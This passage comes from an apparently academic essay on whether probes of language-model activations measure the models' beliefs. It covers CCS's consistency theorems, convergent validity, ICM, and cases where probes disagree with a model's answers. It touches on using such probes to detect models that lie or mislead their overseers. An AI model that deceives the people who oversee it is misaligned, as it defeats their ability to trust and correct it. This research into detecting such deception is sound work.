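| What the model will say | It will answer "no" in character | The resident is told to answer "yes" to everything |
| How likely the text is | The wording is very odd | "Cole is the mayor of Harwick" |

None of these changes gives the model new information about who is mayor, so its belief should stay the same. The last three are easy to make by editing the prompt. The first two happen in the world and cannot affect a trained model's activations unless someone mentions them in the prompt. So a probe never tracks truth or public opinion directly. It can track the model's representation of what people generally say. It can also be more accurate than the model's beliefs, by combining information that the model has but never puts together. Supervised probes are more prone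 to this second problem because training on labels selects for accuracy, however the probe achieves it. Label-free probes can have the same problem if researchers try many directions and keep the most accurate.

The letter shows that the model treats Cole as mayor when it writes letters, but the model may not hold the same belief while it plays the resident. The role could change the belief as well as the answer. To find out, we would need evidence of the belief during the role-play besides the probe's score, such as whether the model writes "Mayor Cole" in a passage where the character's opinion is not at issue.

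### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it has four properties, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They chose these properties so that a representation that has them would play the role of belief in the model and be useful to people.

Accuracy means that the scores are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. This matters because if we attribute beliefs to a model, we do so partly because true beliefs would explain its success, and a representation that was usually wrong could not explain it. Donald Davidson and David Lewis similarly argued that to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we have to begin by assuming that most of what the speaker thinks about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, is true.

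Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, rather than accurate, because a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs. They decided against it because checking a fact is much easier than deciding which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the internet. Accuracy alone cannot identify belief, because too many other properties coincide with truth on settled facts.

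To be coherent, a probe's scores should roughly obey the rules of logic or probability. The method should also extend to compound statements, so that if it works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it works for the two joined by "and". Rewording a statement shouldn't change its score, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise we could say only what the model believes under a particular phrasing. We can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but we do know that it is even or odd. However, many things besides belief are coherent, including what is true in some fictional world.

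Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is mainly for our benefit. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another. It would still have beliefs in a sense, but we couldn't use a probe fitted on cities to learn its beliefs about anything else. Belief probes are meant to read answers we can't check, so this would be a serious loss. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that models don't meet the requirement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

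For CCS, uniformity depends on the direction's orientation as well as the direction itself. If the direction is the same in two subjects but "true" lies at opposite ends, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two methods of reading, so uniformity fails. Choosing the orientation separately for each dataset hides this failure. A direction can also be uniform without having anything to do with belief. For example, one that tracked text length would probably work the same way in every subject.

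The fourth criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation as it would draw on a belief. Suppose the prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The reason for the criterion is that beliefs guide action on nearly every account of them. (Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation in language models include a similar one.)

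It is hard to test whether a model uses a direction as a belief, because beliefs guide action only together with aims. Having more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but their outputs would look quite different. Showing that a model uses a direction is also not enough to show that the direction represents belief, because many directions affect the output. For example, pushing activations along a politeness direction might change the answer.

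Herrmann and Levinstein go further than Borsboom and colleagues by requiring that the model use the representation. Suppose a belief affects a direction that no later layer uses. On the causal account, that direction could still be a valid measure of the belief, just as a thermometer measures a room's temperature without heating it. It would fail the use criterion because it plays no part in what the model does next. That would be acceptable to someone who only wants to monitor the model, but not to someone who claims to have found the belief itself.

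### The criteria as a network of predictions

Together, the four criteria and the rival properties come close to what Cronbach and Meehl asked for. Herrmann and Levinstein's list does not include the predictions about rival properties or about change.

| If the direction carries belief | Where the prediction comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| True statements outscore false ones on simple facts the model relies on | Accuracy | Scores near chance |
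| Scores follow the model where the model is mistaken | Definition of belief | Scores that follow the labels instead |
| Negations get opposite scores and paraphrases equal ones | Coherence | Scores that depend on the phrasing |
| Different methods of measuring the same beliefs agree | Network account | Agreement only between methods that share their data or format |
| Scores stay put when only sentiment, popularity, wording or the character changes | Rival properties | Scores that move with any of these |
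| One direction with one orientation works across subjects | Uniformity | A direction that reverses between subjects |
| Scores change when the model learns that it was wrong | Causal account | Scores that stay put, or that move just as much after an irrelevant remark |
| Altering the activation along the direction changes decisions that depend on the statement | Use | No effect, or the same effect on unrelated decisions |

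A result is weaker evidence that a probe measures belief if the fitting procedure nearly guaranteed that result. Supervised probes are fitted to be accurate on labeled statements, and CCS, a label-free method, is fitted to give opposite scores to the two statements in a contrast pair, so neither result is much evidence of belief when the test data resemble the fitting data. Accuracy is a better test of a label-free probe, provided nobody used the labels to choose its orientation, and consistency under negation is a better test of a supervised probe.

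A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the probe is bad. If a statement and its negation both get high scores, the probe may be bad, or the model may process negation incorrectly, as people sometimes do. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that when two tests disagree, the correlation alone can't show whether the problem is in the first test, the second test or our idea of the construct. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the measure first, at least while benchmark design is immature, and this advice suits probes even better because they are newer. Otherwise, someone attached to a probe could excuse every failure by saying that the model has strange beliefs, and Cronbach and Meehl were clear that a claim can't survive repeated negative results in that way.

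### Is there any belief to measure?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained to predict text could still have beliefs for a probe to measure. Some critics would say that it has none, and the paper quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Representing which statements are true could similarly help a model predict text.

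This is a good answer to the argument from prediction, but it only shows that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models might have no representation that meets their criteria, and they think it would then be of little use to describe models as believing things. Testing the predictions is therefore also a way to test whether models have beliefs. This matters more on the causal account, because a probe for an attribute that doesn't exist cannot be valid, however well it predicts.

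A second kind of scepticism concerns meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein associate it with the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, and with Shanahan. On this view, a model that has only processed text may have no connection to the things the text is about, and so have nothing to hold beliefs about. Some philosophers reply that a model's words can refer to things in the world because of facts outside the model. Others reply that meaning depends on the roles concepts play in relation to one another, which a model could have without perceiving anything. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the dispute aside because they care about states that track truth and guide output. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone who thinks belief requires contact with the world could still doubt that a probe measures belief, even if it passed every test in the table.

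Other philosophers accept that models may have beliefs but don't think we should expect to find them along a direction. On their view, believing something means behaving in a certain pattern. Decision theorists can work out a person's beliefs from preferences alone, and people understood one another's beliefs long before brain scans. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that belief doesn't require inner representations on many accounts, but they favor looking inside models for a practical reason. We can learn what people expect by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. We can, however, inspect all of its activations.

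Part of that case is out of date. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models don't engage in long-term planning, but models now work as agents on long tasks, so there is much more behaviour to interpret. The stronger reason for looking inside a model is that purely behavioural tests are weakest when the model's behaviour is designed to mislead. Still, the objection limits what we could conclude if no direction passed the tests. Linear probes would be unable to read the model's beliefs, but the model might still have them.

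### Should methods made for people apply to models?

Tests made for people can fail on models in ways their designers didn't have to consider. Freiesleben points out that a model may have seen a standard intelligence test's questions and answers in its training text. A theory of human abilities also may not describe a model's abilities. Freiesleben would still start with the human theory and revise it as results come in, arguing that it is mature and that people will understand words like "reasoning" in their ordinary sense whatever researchers intend.

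Applying construct validity to belief probes requires asking what else could have produced a score, but it doesn't require questionnaires written for humans or tables of human norms. Messick explicitly extended the principles of validity beyond tests and people to groups, situations and objects. The everyday idea of belief assumes that a believer has one settled opinion on a question and carries it from one conversation to the next. This assumption is the most likely to cause trouble, because a model might not have such stable opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left open how stable a model's beliefs would have to be over time.

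Psychology's own record of validating its measures is also weak. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Those measures have at least been given to large numbers of people, whereas most belief probes have been fitted to only a handful of models.

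## Why logical consistency cannot single out belief

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief, CCS uses only coherence. It uses only a small part of that criterion, the requirement that the two halves of a contrast pair get opposite scores. Searching for a feature that meets this requirement finds belief only if few other features of the model meet it too. Burns and colleagues argued that few would, but Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that undercut this argument, using only school arithmetic.

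### Any yes-or-no feature gives a perfect loss

Any feature h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question can be turned into a probe that gives the Yes text the score h and the No text the score 1 − h. According to the first theorem, this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answer to every question is h.

In the example below, h is 1 if the question contains the letter "m" and 0 if it doesn't.

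| Question | Correct answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | No |
| Is Tripoli in Libya? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | No |
| Is Rome a country? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Yes |

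The probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than a coin, and its loss is perfect. The general proof follows the same steps. The consistency loss compares p⁺ with 1 − p⁻, and here both equal h. The confidence loss squares the smaller of h and 1 − h, and one of those is always 0. The averaged score for Yes is (h + h) / 2 = h. (A real probe's sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but scores of 0.999 and 0.001 already bring the total loss down to a millionth.)

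Four questions allow 16 features of this kind, and a thousand questions allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In each case, only one feature gives the correct answer to every question. Probes that perfectly minimise a supervised loss can also differ, but they all give the same answers on the training questions, whereas two probes with a perfect CCS loss can disagree about every question.

### Any fitted probe has a counterpart with different answers

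The probes in the first theorem output only 0 and 1. The second theorem covers every probe, including those fitted to real activations. For any fitted probe and any list of yes-or-no answers to the questions, there is a probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss as the fitted one.

To construct it, go through the questions one at a time. Where the fitted probe's answer already matches the list, keep both of its scores. Where it doesn't, replace each score s with 1 − s. The replacement has three effects:

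- The consistency loss is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². The replacement only changes the sign of the number in brackets, so its square stays the same.
- The corrected confidence loss squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The replacement swaps these four numbers around, so the smallest stays the same.
- The averaged score for Yes goes from m to 1 − m, which moves it to the other side of 0.5 and reverses the answer. An average of exactly 0.5 is the one exception, because it stays where it is.

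The theorem needs the corrected, symmetrical confidence loss, because the original one favours low scores.

Reversing all of a probe's answers leaves the corrected loss unchanged. The second theorem shows that reversing its answers on any subset of the questions also leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a probe that is 90% accurate from counterparts that are 50% or 10% accurate.

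### True, or true and commonly believed?

Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. Let x be a sentence and P(x) the claim that x is commonly believed. For any probability function Pr,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

In words, the probability that x is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that x is false or not commonly believed, equals 1, because the second claim is the negation of the first. The same holds if P is any other property, such as being easy to verify online. It also holds for "true or commonly believed" paired with "false and not commonly believed". Both "true" and "true and commonly believed" therefore pass a test that requires the probabilities to sum to 1.

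The formula, like the first theorem, pairs a property of x with the denial of that property, which is different from testing x and not-x for the same property. Suppose a probe tests each text for being "true and commonly believed", and x is a true statement that most people reject or have never heard of. Then x is not commonly believed and not-x is not true, so the probe gives both texts 0 and its consistency loss is 1. CCS would therefore penalise this probe only where the truth is not commonly believed, and a dataset of familiar, settled facts may contain few such cases. A probe for "believed by most people" is harder to rule out, because it gives confident, opposite scores even on misconceptions, as long as most people share an opinion.

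### What a linear probe can reach

Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their theorems prove only that these probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to express them, and the fitting procedure might not find them.

A linear probe can often fit rival sets of answers on the training questions. Schouten and Bloem point out that a probing dataset can easily have fewer examples than an activation has dimensions. With 500 contrast pairs and 4,096-dimensional activations, a probe has more parameters than scores to match, so it can usually reproduce almost any list of answers, including a random one. But a probe fitted to random answers would have a high loss on new questions, because those answers have no pattern that carries over. The rivals that matter are those that keep a low loss on new questions, which requires the model itself to represent the feature they track.

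The model must also represent the feature in a particular form. The probe in the first theorem scores a text highly when the answer word matches the feature, so that "Yes" goes with h = 1 and "No" with h = 0. This is an exclusive or (XOR), which depends on whether two yes-or-no features agree or differ. If we plot the four combinations of two such features as the corners of a square, an XOR groups the diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line can separate one diagonal from the other. A linear probe therefore can't compute the match from separate directions for the feature and the answer word, and the model must already have combined them.

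The online essay *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* observes that truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true because the answer word matches the right answer. The essay also points out how quickly such combinations multiply. Twenty features have over a million XORs of two or more, so a model could hardly set aside capacity for each, although some might get a direction as a by-product of other computations. It is easy to see why a model would compute whether an answer is right, but not why it would compute whether "Yes" matches the presence of the letter "m". A trained model presumably treats these two features differently, although the theorems do not distinguish between them.

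CCS may still succeed in practice, but the theorems show that when it does, the reason lies outside the loss, in which features the model represents prominently, given its training and the prompt, and in how the researchers fit the probe. The most prominent feature may be belief, but when Farquhar and colleagues inserted distractors into the prompts, the probes often followed those instead.

Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar result without inserting anything. They fitted CCS probes to LLaMA 30b, using simple statements about science and companies paired with their negations. In the three layers they report, the total loss was between 0.003 and 0.013, far below the 0.2 that a probe can reach while ignoring its input, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probe had mostly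 learned to detect the word "not", which is the case of the first theorem where h = 1 for every question. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but these probes had a hidden layer, so they could use the differences that remain after subtraction more easily than a strictly linear probe could.

### Would more logic help?

Negation is the simplest logical relation, and an obvious reply is to require consistency under others too. If a probe scores "A" and "B" as true, it should also score "A and B" as true. If A entails B, B should never score lower than A.

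These constraints do eliminate candidates. "Cats are mammals and Tripoli is in Libya" contains an "m", so the letter probe would classify it as true, even though it classifies the second half as false. Majority opinion can fail as well. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third only B. Most believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B".

Logical consistency leaves many other candidates. With N unrelated statements, the rules for "and", "or" and "not" determine the value of every compound from the values of its parts, but they don't constrain the statements themselves, so 2^N consistent assignments remain. For the four statements in the table, that is 16, including one in which Rome is a country and Tripoli is not in Libya. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise expect many structures to remain approximately coherent however varied the sentences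 are. Entailments could reduce the number further, but only the purely logical ones require no outside knowledge. To use the fact that anything in Libya is in Africa, researchers have to supply a piece of geography, which amounts to a label.

Farquhar and colleagues worry that other people's beliefs would also pass a consistency test. A model that predicts text well probably represents what various speakers think, and a sensible speaker's opinions obey roughly the same rules as the model's own. One consistent person's opinions pass the "A and B" test that majority opinion fails. Stricter rules could even favour someone else's beliefs over the model's. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect a model's beliefs to be perfectly coherent, and a simple fictional character's beliefs might be more consistent than those of the model simulating it.

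This argument is about what is likely, so a richer set of constraints might still work better in practice than negation alone. Canavan and colleagues, who tested a range of label-free methods in 2026, hope that more sophisticated consistency properties might help, but they did not study them.

### Listing the candidates

Burns had a different reply, which accepts that several features will pass the consistency test. A model might consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true. It would be unlikely to represent what Bill Gates would think unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could repeatedly search for low-loss directions uncorrelated with those already found, then pick out the model's belief from the list. Burns imagined two to eight candidates and thought that even a thousand would probably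 not change the problem much.

Burns suggested distinguishing the direction for the model's belief from the one for human opinion by asking questions that a very capable model can answer and people can't. On these questions, the direction for human opinion should give scores near 50/50, while the direction for the model's belief should give confident scores.

I think this is the best of the replies because it uses evidence besides consistency, but both steps have problems. If the model and people agree on 90% of a balanced set of questions, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, so a search for uncorrelated directions would find one and miss the other. The list of candidate directions has to come from questions on which the model and people often disagree.

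The choice between candidates depends on scores that express uncertainty, but the CCS loss discourages such scores. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. Canavan and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They fitted probes to Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of solutions to maths problems and political value judgements. Ideally, the maths items would get extreme scores and the political ones would fall in between. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But for every label-free method, the maths items accounted for less than 60% of the variance in the scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. The mixture was artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and value judgements differ somewhat from questions beyond human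 knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions believe. Burns could answer that most of these features stay inactive until a prompt calls for them. That may be true of a plain trivia question, but prompts that involve role-play or deception do call for other people's beliefs, and those are the prompts where we most want to know what the model believes. Neither side has counted the features. Farquhar and colleagues found probes that followed a character's stated opinion, but they concede that such a probe might only detect whether two words in the prompt match.

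For a probe, coherence is what psychologists call evidence of internal structure, which they treat as one source of validity evidence among several. They get such evidence from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together. If answers about sleep, appetite and concentration form such a group, something probably links them, but the correlations can't show whether it is depression, a physical illness or a habit of complaining. To name the factor, psychologists have to read the items and see how the scores relate to other things.

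Schouten and Bloem's exact method ranks all directions at once by how strongly the two halves of a contrast pair move in opposite ways along each one. They applied it to Llama-2-7b and COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects on which CCS averaged 59% accuracy at best. Two directions stood out. The first tracked sentiment, which they identified by reading the items with the most extreme scores. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", for example, the continuation "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. The second agreed with the labels 70% of the time, so they concluded that it probably represented truth. They needed the text of the items to interpret one direction and human labels to interpret the other. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the ranking was much flatter, with no clear cutoff for which directions to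 consider.

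## Convergent validity: when agreement between methods is evidence

Consistency can't show which feature a direction tracks, so we have to compare the direction's scores with other measures of the same beliefs. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of one construct convergent validity. We should expect less agreement when the measures are less reliable. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures could have gone wrong in different ways.

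### How repeatable is a probe?

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies two kinds of reliability from psychology to language models. Test-retest reliability is whether repeated runs of one prompt give the same answer. Parallel-forms reliability is whether prompts that differ only in seemingly irrelevant details give the same answer. A fitted probe always gives the same activation the same score, so retesting a probe requires refitting it, either from another random start or on another sample of questions.

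Schouten and Bloem refitted CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. Every run was 99% accurate on statements about cities, with activations from the answer token. Accuracy on the SNLI dataset ranged from 49% to 90%. Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, so to measure the reliability of their procedure we would have to repeat all ten runs several times and compare the runs kept each time.

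Probe results also depend on the sample and the prompt. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that CCS can fail when the balance of true and false answers changes. Farquhar and colleagues fitted label-free probes to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose when they added an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, especially for probes based on principal components and clustering. The differences were less systematic in two other models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct significantly changed the direction found by supervised probes. Neither result shows only that the probes are unreliable, because such an instruction may change what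 the model works out as well as how well the probe reads it.

Accuracy is only a rough guide to reliability. Two runs that are each 80% accurate can agree on as few as 60% of the questions, if their mistakes don't overlap. The correlation between the two runs' scores for the same statements is a better measure. With CCS, one run may come out reversed, so researchers first have to flip any run that correlates negatively with the others, which they can do without labels.

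### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures, because the noise in one has nothing to do with the noise in the other. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without the noise with a formula called the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose a probe's scores correlate 0.5 with a measure based on the model's answers, and the two have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Even if they measured exactly the same thing, the highest correlation we could expect is the square root of 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.65. Dividing 0.5 by 0.65 gives a correlation corrected for unreliability of about 0.77, which is stronger agreement than the uncorrected 0.5.

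The corrected correlation depends on which reliability goes into the formula. If both measures had a reliability of 0.95 across random starts, it would be only 0.53. But if the measures used different prompts, the relevant reliabilities are those across prompts, which may be much lower.

The formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. If an oddly worded question pushes two probes the same way, the shared error already inflates their observed correlation, and dividing by 0.65 inflates it further. Low reliability can also come from runs that measure different things, rather than from noise. When a prompt contains a distractor, some runs of CCS can track the distractor while others track the right answer, so there is no single measure whose correlation we could correct.

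### How much agreement would independent methods show?

For yes-or-no answers, we can work out how often two methods would agree if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies a and b, they are both right on a share ab of the questions and both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b), so

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two methods are each 80% accurate on yes-no questions and their errors are unrelated, we expect them to agree on about 68 questions out of 100: 64 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong. If they agree on 90 instead, they share 15 of the 20 errors each one makes.

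Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis in this way, averaging over ten random starts of CCS. The two methods agreed more often than the formula predicts in every case tested. Because principal component analysis has no consistency requirement, Farquhar and colleagues took this as a sign that the requirement contributes little.

However, excess agreement doesn't count against belief. Two perfect belief probes would also share errors, because both would reproduce the model's mistakes. The formula applies only if errors are unrelated given the right answer, and a model's misconceptions violate that condition just as a distractor does. To tell whether misconceptions or a distractor caused the shared errors, researchers have to check whether the model treats those statements as true elsewhere.

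The two methods are also more similar than they seem. Principal component analysis maximises a variance that is large when both scores in a pair are far from zero and have opposite signs, and the two CCS losses are low under roughly the same conditions. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) tests another loss on contrast pairs. At one setting, that loss produced a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS.

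Still, CCS and principal components can give different results. Schouten and Bloem's results with activations from the full stop at the end of the text include three clear cases.

| Dataset | CCS (median run) | First principal component | A later component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) |

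In these datasets, the direction with the most variance had little to do with the right answer, and a direction that tracked the answer ranked second or fourth by variance. CCS found that direction anyway. So agreement between the methods rules out a direction that varies a lot without being consistent under negation, but it doesn't rule out a feature that is both prominent and consistent.

High agreement can be weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose every prompt includes a character's opinion, which is right half the time, and two probes each independently match that opinion on 95% of the questions and give the opposite answer on the rest. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of the questions. Each is only 50% accurate, so the formula predicts 50% agreement. Someone without labels would see only the 90% agreement and might conclude that the two methods had found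 the same belief.

### Which comparisons are worth most

A comparison measure is more useful the fewer weaknesses it shares with the probe. The table runs from the least independent to the most.

| Comparison measure | What it shares with a label-free probe | What could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Another label-free probe on the same pairs | Activations, texts and search for a prominent feature | Any prominent distractor |
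| A supervised probe | Activations and usually texts | A feature that matches the labels |
| The model's answers | The prompt and the model's computation | A prompt that changes what the model says |
| Label-free elicitation from output probabilities | Search for a concept the model finds prominent | A concept more prominent than truth |
| Choices that depend on the belief | Only the model, if the setting is new | A role or aim present in both settings |

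The order of the middle rows is debatable. Label-free elicitation ranks above a single answer because it draws on many examples at once, but it may share more with CCS when the data contain a strong distractor.

A supervised probe can't easily track a distractor that is unrelated to its labels, so its agreement with CCS rules out some errors that agreement between CCS and a second label-free probe would not. But two probes that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the questions, whatever they track. Comparing them therefore gives us much evidence about belief only on questions where the right answer and the model's belief might differ.

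Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained supervised probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Across all the questions, the other model's activations often worked about as well. This is weak evidence that models lack special access to their own correctness, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. When the researchers tested the probes only on questions where the models differed, a model's own activations gave a small but significant advantage on factual questions, but none in maths. These probes predict success rather than belief in a statement, but restricting the test to cases of disagreement would also work for belief probes.

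Probing a model and asking it questions are different methods, but they aren't fully independent, because the probe may detect only the answer the model is about to give. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reports a probe that scored 0.985 this way but fell to chance on a test that separated belief from output.

Choices, such as whether to recommend an umbrella, offer the best check because they need not mention the statement. The closest evidence on how well such comparisons work concerns attitudes. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable, but they did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some of the correlations were negative. Correcting for attenuation wouldn't help, because it increases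 a correlation's magnitude without changing its sign. If a model's questionnaire answers can differ from its behaviour, a probe that agrees with the model's answers still needs to be checked against what the model does.

### Label-free answers from output probabilities

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which uses a model's output probabilities, rather than a probe, to label a dataset. ICM looks for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each one from the others. For example, the model can confidently label a new sum if the examples in the prompt mark correct sums as true and incorrect sums as false, but not if their labels are random.

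The score for a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, ICM could do well by giving every example the same label. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true.

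Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. ICM keeps any change that raises the score. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the later the step. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels or put them into its prompt.

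On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels. CCS reached 63.0%, even with the best layer and the better orientation. On solutions to maths problems, the accuracies were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0%, in the same order.

If the TruthfulQA accuracies refer to the same questions, ICM and CCS agreed on at most 72% of them. At least one was therefore a poor measure of what the model believed, more likely CCS. ICM had an advantage because it adjusted the whole model, while CCS was limited to a single direction, but ICM's success suggests that the model contained information a better probe could find.

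Two further results make ICM attractive as a comparison. First, when Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, models did substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the errors, are closer to the model's own understanding of what is correct, as we would want from a measure of belief. The result would also fit if the labels reflected the model's understanding of what people count as correct. Second, when every starting label was wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, apparently because "true" and "false" keep enough of their usual meaning for ICM to recover the right orientation. ICM could therefore help choose a probe's orientation without human labels, which CCS has no way to do.

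But ICM, like CCS, depends on the concept being prominent. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. That kind of failure is fairly harmless, since nobody would mistake chance performance for a discovery, but it is worse when a different concept is more prominent than the intended one. Canavan and colleagues used comments from the website PolitiFact, which had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods, including label-free probes and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, did well with prompts about leaning and poorly with prompts about accuracy. In that relative of ICM, the model repeatedly relabels the data using its own previous labels as examples. On data like these, a probe and an output-based method could agree closely because both had sorted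 the comments by political leaning.

### When the probe and the output disagree

In early work, researchers often found that probes were more accurate than the model's own answers, and some concluded that models "lie". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how often these disagreements looked like lying. They trained supervised probes on two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model's output were. They used the word "deception", in quotation marks, only when the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong.

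Such cases were uncommon on two of the three datasets. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the output was unsure. Each did better on some questions, so averaging the two improved on the probe in four of six comparisons. The third dataset, CREAK, had more "deception" but also many probe errors. GPT-J's answers there were 50.4% accurate, about chance, while the probe's were 71.0% accurate. That gap may reflect the question format more than hidden knowledge, because the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models had seen none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers on CREAK became 4 points more accurate than the probe's.

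In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) identified the cause of one disagreement between a probe and a model's answers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, although only half of the conclusions were valid. A supervised probe, tested on arguments with structures absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

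The model's output scores contain much of the information that its answers appear to lack. Before it answers, the model gives YES and NO a score each, and the gap between those scores had an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe. The gap was larger for valid conclusions, but it favoured YES every time. Changing only the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, the probe's advantage in AUROC over the gap shrank to about 0.01.

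Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance. If the output scores still rank the items well, the cut-off is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the output omits something the probe detects, though the omission needn't be intentional. If neither does, there may be nothing to find, as was nearly the case when the model had to follow an ant along a path too long for it to track (0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the output scores). A supervised probe that ranks the items well may still be using something other than the model's verdict. When Villuri and colleagues showed the model only the conclusion, without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, and much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

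Outputs can be wrong in a more extreme way. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its output scores had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model had apparently judged the arguments well but swapped the letters, so a perfect belief probe would have disagreed with nearly every answer.

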